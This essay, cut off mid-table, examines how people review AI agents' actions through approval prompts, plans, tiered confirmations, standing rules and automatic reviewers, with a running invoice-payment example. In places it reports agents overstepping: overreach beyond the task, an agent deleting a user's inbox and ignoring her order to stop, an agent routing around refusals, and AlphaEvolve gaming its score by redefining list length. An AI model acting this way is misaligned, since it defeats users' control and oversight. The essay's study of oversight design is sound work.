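# Approving AI Actions Instead of Editing Drafts: How People Verify What They Authorise

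## How approving an action differs from editing a draft

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, files, email or payments. A chatbot only returns text, so someone who asks one for a letter still has to read it, fix it and send it. An agent has an intent-based interface, which means the person states the result they want, and the agent works out the steps and takes them. The person only says yes or no at certain points.

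Companies that sell agents rely on those yes-or-no points as a safeguard. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, its July 2025 announcement of an agent with its own virtual computer, OpenAI promised that the agent would ask users for permission before "actions of consequence". According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the major agent platforms have independently arrived at much the same design, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, a person gets structured information about it, and work resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. The document also warns that oversight of one action at a time is "already showing strain".

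### One request, from goal to payment

In an invented example, an office manager asks an agent to pay 40 supplier invoices. Two of the invoices are wrong, though nobody in the office knows it yet, and a wrong payment would cost the firm $400 on average.

The agent searches the mailbox for the invoices, reads the amounts, looks up each supplier's bank details and fills in a payment form. These steps don't move money, so the software may let the agent do them unattended. Before the first transfer, the software pauses and displays an approval prompt, which is a request that a person allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. The manager sees a supplier's name, an amount and an account number, clicks to allow the transfer, and the bank sends the money. The prompt for the next transfer then appears. Unless the manager opens the invoice, those three fields are the only information they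 have for deciding whether to allow a transfer.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a real approval prompt, a card that shows the app and the proposed action. Its buttons may let the user deny the action, allow it once, allow low-risk actions from then on or, on some personal accounts, always allow supported actions. A user who picks "always allow" sets a standing rule, a permission given in advance for a kind of action. The user can block or allow the action with these buttons but can't change it.

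Sometimes no person sees the approval prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automatic reviewer, which allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person, would become the standard setting for many users of the company's programming agent. An October update extended the plan to most Claude apps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

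### From giving commands to checking results

In *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen (2023) divided the history of computing into three ways of instructing a machine. From about 1945, people submitted a whole batch of instructions, often on punched cards, and collected the output later, often the next morning. A single mistake could ruin the whole batch. From about 1964, they gave one command at a time and could see its result before giving the next, as people still do on Macintoshes and smartphones. With generative AI, the user specifies the outcome and the machine works out the procedure, which Nielsen called intent-based outcome specification.

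Command-based interaction let users see the result of each command and change course, so they did much of their checking as they worked. Someone who pays 40 invoices by hand opens each one, types the amount, and may notice that the firm paid this supplier last week. If an agent enters the payments instead, the person loses that chance to notice. Nielsen wrote in 2023 that people who do not know how a machine did something can find it harder to correct problems.

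Three years later, Nielsen's *Intent by Discovery* argued that the user changes from an operator into a supervisor, who must also tell the agent its constraints and the limits of its authority. Execution takes little effort and "evaluation becomes the bottleneck", so a good interface lets the user verify quickly and accurately that the output matches the goal. *18 Predictions for 2026* (Nielsen, 2026) went further and described a "Review Paradox", in which checking AI work is often harder than doing the work oneself, yet is the only job left for people. It predicted that people would approve actions without real oversight once an audit took more effort than the agent had saved. These are an experienced designer's judgements, without measurements to support them.

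Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). These shares are estimates, because a language model classified the decisions from transcripts, and they may not hold in other settings, such as an accounts office. Each instruction set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The average was about 12 in expert sessions and about five in novice sessions, so the people best able to judge the steps handed over more of them at a time.

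### Draft, plan, action, result

"Approval" covers several kinds of request, which differ a lot in what the person can see and change, and in how serious a mistake would be.

| What the person accepts | What they see | What they can change | What happens if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A draft, such as an email to a supplier | The whole text | Any word of it | Nothing until someone sends it; then the error goes out under the sender's name |
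| A plan, such as a list of steps for paying the invoices | The intended steps in outline, before work starts | The steps, their order and their limits | Every later step may inherit the mistake, though there is still time to stop |
| A single action, such as one transfer | A short description of what will run next | Usually nothing: they allow it or refuse it | The effect follows at once, and undoing it may be impossible |
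| A finished result, such as 40 completed payments | The outcome, often with a record of the steps | Whatever is still open to repair | The harm has already happened, and the person has missed the chance to limit it |

A mistake in a draft does little harm while it is still a draft. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that agents use drafts, dry runs and deletions to a recycle bin wherever the task permits, and that high-impact actions generally require a preview, a confirmation or an explicit approval. Nielsen similarly points out that undoing becomes harder once the system has sent an email, booked a ticket or changed a shared document.

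Plan approval means accepting, changing or refusing a list of intended steps before work starts. Its advantage is that it comes early, but a sensible plan such as "Pay every invoice that arrived in March" can still lead to bad payments if two of those invoices contain errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

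AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by agents, separates approving an action from approving a plan. A buyer who is present sees and approves the exact checkout, and a cryptographic hash ties the approval to that checkout only. A buyer who is absent approves a set of constraints, and the agent later assembles a purchase that fits them. Software can verify that the purchase meets those constraints, but it can't check for a condition the buyer forgot to set, so a spending cap would let through any wrong invoice below it. The signed records also serve as evidence in a dispute, including of what the buyer saw, so a careless approval could count against the person who gave it.

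The distinctions in the table are not fixed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes human modification of proposed actions among the features that platforms now offer. If the manager can correct the amount on a payment form before approving it, the form works partly like a draft.

A person reviewing a finished result has the most to look at, but this helps less than one would expect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants had the agent's trace, a record of its steps and reasons, with summaries in between, but they missed small errors that had a large impact.

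### Why an editor reads and an approver may not

An editor has to read a draft to find the sentences that need changing, and gets a better text in return. A person can approve an action without reading anything. On the 38 correct invoices, a manager who studies every document clicks "allow" just as a manager who studies none of them does, but takes longer.

Behaviour in Claude Code fits this account. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the agent's plans, and suspects that many users click through the prompts by reflex. The contrast is only suggestive, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic concedes, and users may reject a plan simply because they would rather do the job another way. Still, a plan gives users something to disagree with, which a single command seldom does.

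Editing a draft does not guarantee that people check it either. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors answer patients' questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing an AI draft. The doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly. An answer took 28 seconds on average with a draft and 52 seconds without one. Nearly all of that saving came from the 110 drafts the doctors left unchanged, which took about 21 seconds each, going by the study's averages. The drafts they changed took 50 seconds, about as long as writing from scratch. One doctor kept a draft's advice that patients wait a week before washing their hair in the bath because it was "not completely wrong", although the doctor would have advised two weeks.

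Sending a draft unedited amounts to approving it. In this case, patients were not worse off as a result. Other doctors, who did not know how each answer was written, rated the answers edited from drafts above those written from scratch for accuracy, completeness and safety. Light checking did little harm because the drafts were mostly good. It would have done more harm with worse drafts, unless people check more carefully when quality drops.

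People who edit a draft do check it to some extent. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 30 beginners edited AI drafts of audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is on the screen. The beginners deleted more and did more heavy rewriting when the drafts were poorer, but the existing wording could steer their edits, and they left some subtle inaccuracies in place. Editing and approving therefore differ in degree. Editing makes people likely to read the text and lets them fix the problems they find, while an approval prompt does much less to encourage reading and usually leaves refusal as the only way to deal with a problem.

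### When an approval protects

The verification problem is that an approval protects only if the reviewer has the evidence, ability, time and attention to refuse. The office manager needs to see the invoice and the order behind it, because a name and an amount look the same whether the bill is right or wrong. The manager also has to know what the firm bought. Looking it up has a verification cost, the time and effort a person needs to find out whether an action is right, and somebody has to allow for this time and effort 40 times. The manager must still examine the thirty-eighth prompt after 37 good ones, despite automation complacency, people's tendency to check a system less when it usually works. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents require all of this at once, because the approver has to judge each step as an expert would, keep track of the plan and earlier actions, and foresee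 side effects, while also being the user who wants the job finished. Their position paper draws on earlier research, so it makes the demand plausible but does not measure how often people meet it.

Measuring that takes three terms.

| Term | Meaning | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | The share of wrong or harmful actions that the reviewer stops | The manager refuses one of the two wrong payments: 50% |
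| False approval | Approval of an action that the reviewer should have refused | The other wrong payment goes out, at an average loss of $400 |
| False refusal | Refusal of an action that the reviewer should have allowed | The manager blocks a correct payment, and a supplier waits for the money |

None of these can be calculated from the share of prompts a person approves. A manager who approves everything makes the right decision on 38 of 40 invoices (95%), with a catch rate of zero and an expected loss of $800. A perfect reviewer also approves 95% of the invoices, as does someone who refuses two at random and would stop a wrong payment in about one batch in ten. Likewise, the 97% approval rate in Claude Code could reflect excellent review or none, and we can't tell which without knowing which commands were dangerous.

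## Stating a goal and agreeing a plan that can be checked

Whether a payment is wrong depends partly on what the office manager asked for. If the manager asked only to "Pay the March supplier invoices", an agent that pays a bill for chairs nobody ordered has followed the request, and the manager has no agreed rule to check the payment against.

### Outcome, constraints and limits

Nielsen divides a usable intent into three parts: the desired outcome, the constraints on acceptable behaviour, and the delegation boundary, which sets what the system may do. "Plan my Chicago trip" lacks most of this, so the agent doesn't know the budget, which meetings cannot move, or whether it may buy tickets or only prepare options. For long jobs, Nielsen recommends showing the user a "run contract" before the work starts. It gives the expected time, a cost cap, a definition of "done" and hard limits, such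 as no emails to anyone outside the firm.

The manager could rewrite the invoice request like this:

> Prepare payments for the 40 supplier invoices in the March folder by Friday. Include an invoice only if it matches a purchase order on supplier, items and price, the warehouse has confirmed the delivery, and we have not already paid that invoice number. Take bank details from our supplier file. Send no transfer without my approval, and do not edit orders, delivery records or the supplier file. Put every other invoice on a separate list, with the reason you left it out. You have finished when all 40 are either ready for approval or on that list.

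| Condition | Part of the intent | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice matches an order on supplier, items and price | Constraint | An inflated price, or a bill for something nobody ordered |
| The warehouse has confirmed the delivery | Constraint | A bill for goods that never arrived |
| The firm has not paid this invoice number before | Constraint | A duplicate payment |
| Bank details come from the supplier file | Constraint | A transfer to an account that a fraudster put on a fake invoice |
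| No transfers without approval, no edits to records | Delegation boundary | A payment sent early, or an order altered so that the invoice matches it |
| All 40 invoices are ready or on the list | Outcome | An invoice that the agent skipped |

A program can check most of these conditions, and a person can check them quickly with the invoice and the order side by side. "Make sure the prices are reasonable" would be much harder to check, because someone first has to decide what counts as reasonable. But the conditions catch only the kinds of error the manager thought of. If the supplier delivered broken chairs, or billed one order twice under two invoice numbers, the payments could still meet every condition.

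### Why the first version is incomplete

One response is to write longer instructions, and people who use AI a lot already do. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals to describe a months-long project twice, once for a new human colleague and once for an AI. The AI version averaged 346 words and the human version 175. Participants gave colleagues a direction, like a compass, and left them room to explore. For the AI they laid "railway tracks" by prescribing the outputs, the sources to use and the points at which to stop and ask. One participant, who was delegating a literature review, told the AI to wait for approval of its search criteria before searching. Participants expected an AI to follow instructions literally and otherwise to "steamroll right ahead".

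Nobody carried out these instructions, so the study is evidence of what people believe about AI, not of whether longer instructions get better work. The participants were also technical staff at one institution. Even they did not think exhaustive instructions were ideal. They wanted an AI that would question the goal before starting, partly because people often "don't necessarily have a clear picture of what [they] want".

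Sometimes a request omits a condition because the person writing it doesn't know the condition exists. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *WAYPOINT*. One described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Another said some constraints existed only "in someone's head".

In other cases the condition doesn't exist until someone sees a result and dislikes it. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind agent that writes programs, scores them and keeps varying them in search of a higher score. The user supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluation function that calculates the score. The mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments and often ran short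 ones, changed the set-up and started again before committing to a run of several days. The paper calls this intentmaking, which means discovering, framing and refining a goal by interacting with the system.

One participant, a mathematician, wanted to slice all the edges of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. The participant knew the goal from the start but had to work out what should count as progress, because scoring only the number of cuts didn't show the agent whether it was getting closer. The participant and the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit for near misses, with a high penalty for each missed edge because slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing them all. Scores could also rise without any progress. In one experiment, the agent wrote a program that redefined the "length" of a list, a trick few people would think to forbid in advance.

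The interface included a quick test stage for catching such problems before a long run. One user found it easier "to see what it guessed and then try and correct it" than to think everything through first. The study had no comparison group, so we don't know how much the test stage improved the results. It also concerned experiments that people could repeat, whereas the office manager can't work out what they want by sending 40 payments and reviewing them afterwards, so a trial has to be harmless. Petridis and colleagues propose a "test run", a miniature version of the whole job. The agent might prepare three transfers without sending them, and the manager might notice that one order arrived in two deliveries and that the request has no rule for this.

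Nielsen, in *Intentmaking, Sensemaking, and AI Boundary Objects*, describes the same process as movement between three layers: a loose ambition, the criteria that make it workable, and the form of the goal that the system actually optimises. "Improve customer retention" could mean fewer cancellations, more loyalty, more short-term subscription revenue or less annoyance, and an agent might act quite differently for each. Nielsen also recommends explicit locks, such as letting an agent change its search strategy but not the evaluation function. The ban on editing purchase orders is such a lock, because without it the agent could edit the orders to make any invoice match.

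### What a plan shows and what it leaves out

Plan approval gives the manager a chance to find gaps in the request before work starts. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a design in which the user sees a list of steps, can edit it directly or by sending a message, and must accept it before the agent begins. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) planned jointly with agents because an agent left alone often fills gaps in its instructions badly.

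For the invoices, the plan might be to collect the files, match them to orders, look for duplicates, prepare the transfers and list the exceptions. This shows the manager whether a step is missing or the agent has the wrong folder, but not what the agent will count as a match or whether it will misread an account number. In *Magentic-UI*, the displayed plan also differs from the agent's internal representation, so the software has to translate the user's edits.

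Plans also rest on assumptions that they may not state. Felder and colleagues built a plan format that lists what the job excludes, which sources the agent inspected and which it could not reach. It also lists each assumption and labels its support as evidence in the code, a named outside source, a check still to come, or nothing. A plan for the invoices might contain the line "Assumption: the supplier file is up to date. Evidence: none. If false, money goes to an old account." The manager would then know to check the supplier file.

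Sixteen developers used this format for one task and the ordinary plan mode of a programming agent for another. With the new format they took longer but felt more in control, and more of their changes concerned what the software should do and how to verify it. That shift is encouraging, though a feeling of control is weak evidence that people catch more errors. To spare people a string of confirmations, the system treats every assumption that the reviewer does not reject as accepted, so acceptance doesn't show whether anyone checked an assumption or even read it.

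People often read plans lightly. Of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed, six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or moved straight on. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or meant to inspect the result. Felder and colleagues also cite a workplace system called HULA, in which engineers approved 82% of the coding plans, though the approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully they read them.

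Reading a plan closely does not ensure that the agent will follow it. One practitioner saw an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of the work.

### What happened when people could edit the plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether taking part in planning helps people judge an agent. They recruited 248 people online to supervise an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation, including a currency exchange, a credit card payment and a trip to Japan. Three of the agent's initial plans were correct and three had flaws. Everyone saw the plans, but only about half could edit them. Within each of these two groups, about half could check and correct each action as the agent carried out the plan, which made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

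| Share of correct results | No involvement | Checked actions only | Edited plans only | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Changing an alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing fixed a few of the currency exchanges but introduced errors into some of the alarms, where people changed a plan that had been correct. Across all six tasks, the groups did not differ significantly.

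The researchers also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. They counted trust as appropriate if someone trusted a plan with a perfect quality rating or distrusted any other plan. In all four groups, trust was appropriate in 50% or 51% of cases. Someone who trusted all six original plans without reading them would have scored 50%, because three were perfect. Taking part in planning did not lead people to trust the agent more appropriately, but it made them less confident in the plans and increased their mental effort and frustration.

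This measure has a weakness, because it is based only on the quality of the plan and not on how the agent carried it out. The plan for Japan was flawless, so trusting it counted as appropriate, yet the agent working alone got the trip right only 6% of the time. The credit card plan had flaws, so trusting it counted as a mistake, although the agent working alone succeeded 78% of the time. The currency exchange is a clearer case, because 89% and 80% of people in the two groups that could not edit trusted the plan, and it failed every time.

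The flaw in that plan was hard to see. The task needed two transactions, and the plan put both in one step, but this agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one out. The tutorial explained this rule, but to anyone who forgot it, the plan would have looked like a sensible description of both transactions.

Some errors arose only in execution. The agent had a perfect plan in 717 cases, but the result was still wrong in 235 of them, about a third. In 49% of these failures, the agent chose the right actions but got a detail wrong. In another 49%, it produced no valid action for a step, and in the remaining 3% it chose the wrong action. A wrong detail is the most worrying of these for the office manager, because "Pay the supplier" can be a perfect step in a plan while the transfer has the wrong account number, and checking the plan would not reveal the mistake. In the Japan task,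 the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not fit the request, and people who could check its actions sometimes corrected the choice.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model, so current agents should fail far less often. I don't expect the trust problem to shrink as quickly, because newer models also write more convincing plans.

### Questions at the start and questions during the work

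An agent can also ask for what is missing, and people seem to respond more readily to questions than to plans, which they can accept with one click. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, gave 24 spreadsheet users an agent that asked clarifying questions and then proposed a plan. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions. Only ten participants changed the first plan in any way, and only two edited it directly, although 14 praised the option. On average, participants each stated about four requirements in reply to questions and fewer than one after seeing the plan.

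Sessions with the questions and the plan averaged 10.4 minutes, against 8.8 with an agent that started work immediately, but people needed fewer rounds of correction (1.4 against 2.2). The finished workbooks were similar. Needing fewer corrections is a modest gain for a spreadsheet, which anyone can correct afterwards, but it would matter more for payments, where a correction may come too late.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the timing of clarification affects an agent's success. In more than 6,000 runs, the researchers removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at a fixed point in the agent's work. On short tasks with software tools, agents that learned the missing part of the goal 10% of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts in 78% of cases. The rate was 50% when they learned it 30% of the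 way through, and 40% when they never learned it. Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, remained useful until about halfway.

Clarifying a goal can still help late in a task, so the paper goes too far in concluding that it loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of the work. In programming tasks, agents succeeded 71% of the time when they received goal information 90% of the way through, compared with 46% without it. In simulated office work, the timing made little difference. Asking early is still safer because late answers also waste work, but the agents did not ask early on their own. Of the three models tested on the office tasks, one first asked 43% of the way through on average, another halfway through, and the third never asked.

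Asking everything at the start makes the user read questions that may turn out not to matter. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) scores each question by how much of the user's attention it takes. Every question counts as one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is avoidable. A question is worth asking if the answer is necessary, the agent cannot find it in the conversation or with its tools, and the user can supply it. "Should I pay invoices that have no purchase order?" might score 1.2 units for the manager, while a rambling question about a bank account that is already in the supplier file might score 2.5.

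In customer service and shopping tasks, limiting agents to one to three questions cut measured user effort by 36–73%, while agents kept 86–94% of the task score they earned with unlimited questions. The users were simulated, though human raters mostly agreed with the measure about which conversations took more effort. The limit did not apply to confirmations that the rules required, so the result does not support removing approval prompts. Losing a tenth of the score may be acceptable in shopping but not in paying suppliers.

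Questions during the work interrupt the person and may leave the agent waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models these two effects separately for several agents that share one person. An agent can search for the answer itself, but each failure makes the next search less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a missing order number is somewhere in the mailbox, and that a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success, the second 17% and the third 10%. At some point asking becomes better than searching again. The model also implies that an agent with other work to do may do better to ask sooner, because the person can reply while that work continues.

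For the office manager, this suggests settling general rules at the start, such as what to do about part deliveries, and leaving questions about particular invoices until they come up. The agent can then set the doubtful invoice aside, ask about it, and carry on with the others. In the model, the person's answer is always correct, but a manager who replies from a meeting without opening the invoice may be wrong.

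## Choosing which actions need approval

After the manager accepts a plan for the 40 invoices, the agent may take hundreds of steps to carry it out, from opening messages to filling in payment forms. Products have four main ways of choosing which steps need a person's approval, and often combine them. The table shows how each design handles the same step, the agent's attempt to email a supplier about a missing order number.

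| Design | What happens to the email | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | A prompt appears, as it does for every other step | The manager, at the time |
| Approval by tier | A prompt appears because an email reaches someone outside the firm and is hard to take back. Reading the invoice needed no prompt | The product's designer sets the tiers, and the manager decides on the email |
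| Standing rules | The software applies the manager's rule for sending messages: allow, ask or never | The manager, in advance, unless the rule is "ask" |
| Automatic review | A program judges whether the email fits the request, then sends it, blocks it or passes it to the manager | The program, with the manager as a fallback |

Even products that do the same job differ in which actions need approval. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared the default rules of six programming agents. When using their built-in tools to change a file in the user's project, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot ask first, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor make the change without asking. For files outside the project folder, Cursor still allows the change, Claude Code asks, and Gemini CLI refuses.

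Regulators have started to specify which actions need approval. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), Singapore's governance framework names four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries set by the user. In the invoice job, these might be an unusually large payment, any transfer at all, a bill ten times the supplier's normal amount, and the manager's ban on editing purchase orders.

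### OpenAI's three tiers

OpenAI published one of the clearest tier systems in January 2025 for Operator, an agent that used a web browser. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) sorts tasks and actions by how much harm they could do, to the user or to others, and how easily someone could reverse it. This produces three levels of control above the actions that the agent takes freely:

- **Confirmation.** Operator asks before it completes a purchase, sends an email or deletes a calendar event.
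- **Watch mode.** On sites where a mistake could cost more, such as email services, Operator pauses whenever the user becomes inactive or leaves the page.
- **Refusal.** Operator declines some tasks altogether, including bank transactions and share trading.

Operator should therefore have refused to pay the manager's invoices by bank transfer, however willing the manager was to approve each one.

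OpenAI also ran the model without these safeguards on 100 typical requests. It made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, and a user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient, a wrong item in a food order and a medication reminder with the wrong date. A user can correct the reminder in time only if they notice the error before the dose is due.

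OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%, which looks optimistic. In 607 test tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it, so a 90% cut would require users to catch almost every mistake they were shown. If they caught half, confirmations would stop about 46% of mistakes.

OpenAI's agents have continued to ask for approval at a high rate. A May 2025 update to Operator raised the rate to 94%, and OpenAI reported that the agent now asked before every financial transaction in the test set. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives 91% for Operator's successor, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and again 100% for financial transactions. The new agent was less reliable at refusing high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts. It refused 89% of them, compared with 92% and 98% for two versions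 of Operator.

OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent still lists all three tiers (confirmations, refusals and watch mode), and the 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 covers OpenAI's tests of confirmations and of accidental data destruction. OpenAI's developer guide, which covers GPT-6 Astra, recommends that companies building their own agents keep users in control of purchases, data transmission (including typing sensitive information into a form), destructive changes and anything else that is hard to reverse. IT Brief UK reported when GPT-5.4 came out that developers can set confirmation policies to suit their own tolerance for risk.

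OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions. Fewer bad actions should therefore reach users, but users still have to recognise the ones that do.

Other companies let the reviewer do more than approve or reject an action. Bengio and colleagues describe a tier in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that hands control back to the person, who can correct the details before the action runs. They also recommend relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. For the office manager, this would mean checking whether past payments were correct, not just whether someone approved them.

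### What happened when users wrote the rules

Tiers reflect the designer's view of what is risky, and users may disagree. Standing rules let them decide for themselves, once for each kind of action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether such rules protect people better than other designs.

The participants were 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which involved an inbox, a ride to the airport and some travel plans. The day's goals required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the task required or authorised. One was reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

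Yan compared three designs. With per-action approval, participants allowed or denied all 18 actions. With automatic review, a language model allowed eight actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. With standing rules, before the day began, participants chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

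| | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review and took 13 seconds less than per-action approval, but neither difference was reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Under all three designs, most required actions went ahead and participants felt similarly in control.

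The next table shows how often people approved each overreach action when prompted. With standing rules, only people who had chosen "ask" for that kind of action saw the prompt, so those figures come from 23 to 31 people per row.

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
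| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which leaves the decision until the AI attempts the action. They set 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the 245 overreach actions in this group (seven for each of 35 people), "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through and "ask" rules produced 199 prompts. People approved 133 of those prompts, which accounts for about 90% of the overreach that went ahead.

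The gap between standing rules and per-action approval comes from how people answered the prompts. Choosing "ask" can't fully explain it, because people with per-action approval also got a prompt for every overreach action, and they blocked more. If people with standing rules had approved prompts at the 40% rate seen with per-action approval, about 80 overreach actions would have gone through instead of 133. Even with the 15 that went through automatically, standing rules would then have blocked about 61% of overreach, much like per-action approval.

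Selection may explain some of this. People who chose "never" for private information would probably have refused to let the assistant read their messages, but they never saw that prompt, so they aren't counted in its approval rate. Selection explains less about the purchases. Even if everyone who saw no prompt for the travel insurance is counted as refusing it, 19 of 35 people (54%) approved it, compared with 35% under per-action approval.

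Yan's data can't show what else made people more willing. Writing rules may have made them feel that the assistant was already under control, but this is a guess. They hadn't simply wanted these actions all along. Yan asked everyone about similar examples before the simulated day, and people with "ask" rules later approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions for which they had answered "never".

Overreach in this experiment was not always harmful. Most people approved the call to the airport under every design, and some would probably have welcomed it. The experiment also covered only a short scripted day, and nobody could lose real money or data. Yan, the sole author, had no access to an ethics board and ran the study without formal review, though participants gave informed consent.

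Assignment to groups was also not fully random. Yan assigned participants randomly at first, then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone to bring its size closer to the others. Among the 94 eligible participants recruited before this extension, the gap between standing rules and per-action approval was larger (25 points), but only 16 of them were in the standing-rules group.

The categories were so broad that "ask" was often a sensible choice. "Never spend money" would have blocked the unwanted lounge pass, but also the airport ride the user had requested. But a "never" rule for private information would have blocked two cases of overreach and no required actions. Only 10 of the 35 people chose that rule, though they had no way of knowing beforehand what it would block.

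Narrower rules could settle more decisions. Yan suggests that software could look for patterns in a user's answers and propose a rule for them to confirm, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient. The office manager might allow payments when the invoice matches an order and the account number is the same as last time, and review the rest herself. This rule would still allow the payment for the broken chairs, as would the conditions in her original request.

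### What practitioners say they allow

Software developers have had more practice with approval prompts than most people. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. About a third had become less careful over time.

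In the survey, 77% of practitioners check more carefully when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all (98%) are more willing to grant read-only permission than other kinds, and 81% are more willing to grant access when it has clear bounds. More than half would never grant access to sensitive data (62%) or to email or other personal information (59%), and 56% would never grant administrator rights.

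These figures are self-reported by volunteers, and Yan's results suggest that people may be less strict when a prompt arrives. In Yan's study, most people with an "ask" rule let the assistant read their bank transactions and private messages. The two groups aren't directly comparable, though, since the volunteers were professionals talking about their own work and Yan's participants were members of the public in a simulation.

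Interviewees also said they click through familiar prompts or approve actions because a deadline is close. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as a preference. This conclusion is a problem for any system that learns rules from past clicks. Asking the user to confirm each new rule, as Yan proposes, helps only if the user reads the rule more carefully than the prompts that led to it.

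Permitting an action is also different from requesting it. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others too. Nothing blocked the extra changes because the agent's permissions allowed them. Limiting its access to that project's folder would have blocked them.

### Limits in words and limits in software

Another interviewee refused several requests from a programming agent. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate controls for refusing one action and for ruling out a whole approach. For example, an agent that is refused access to a password file can still look for the password elsewhere, unless the user also rules out anything that needs the password.

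Both of these are written instructions, however, and an agent can fail to follow them. Yan cites a 2026 Fast Company report about an AI safety director at Meta who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Evidently no separate program was checking for her confirmation before each deletion, so she relied entirely on the agent to follow her instructions.

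Zhong and colleagues found many similar failures when they collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, about programming agents that misused files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. They sorted the causes into three groups, and one report could have several causes.

| Source of the problem | Reports | What went wrong |
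|---|---|---|
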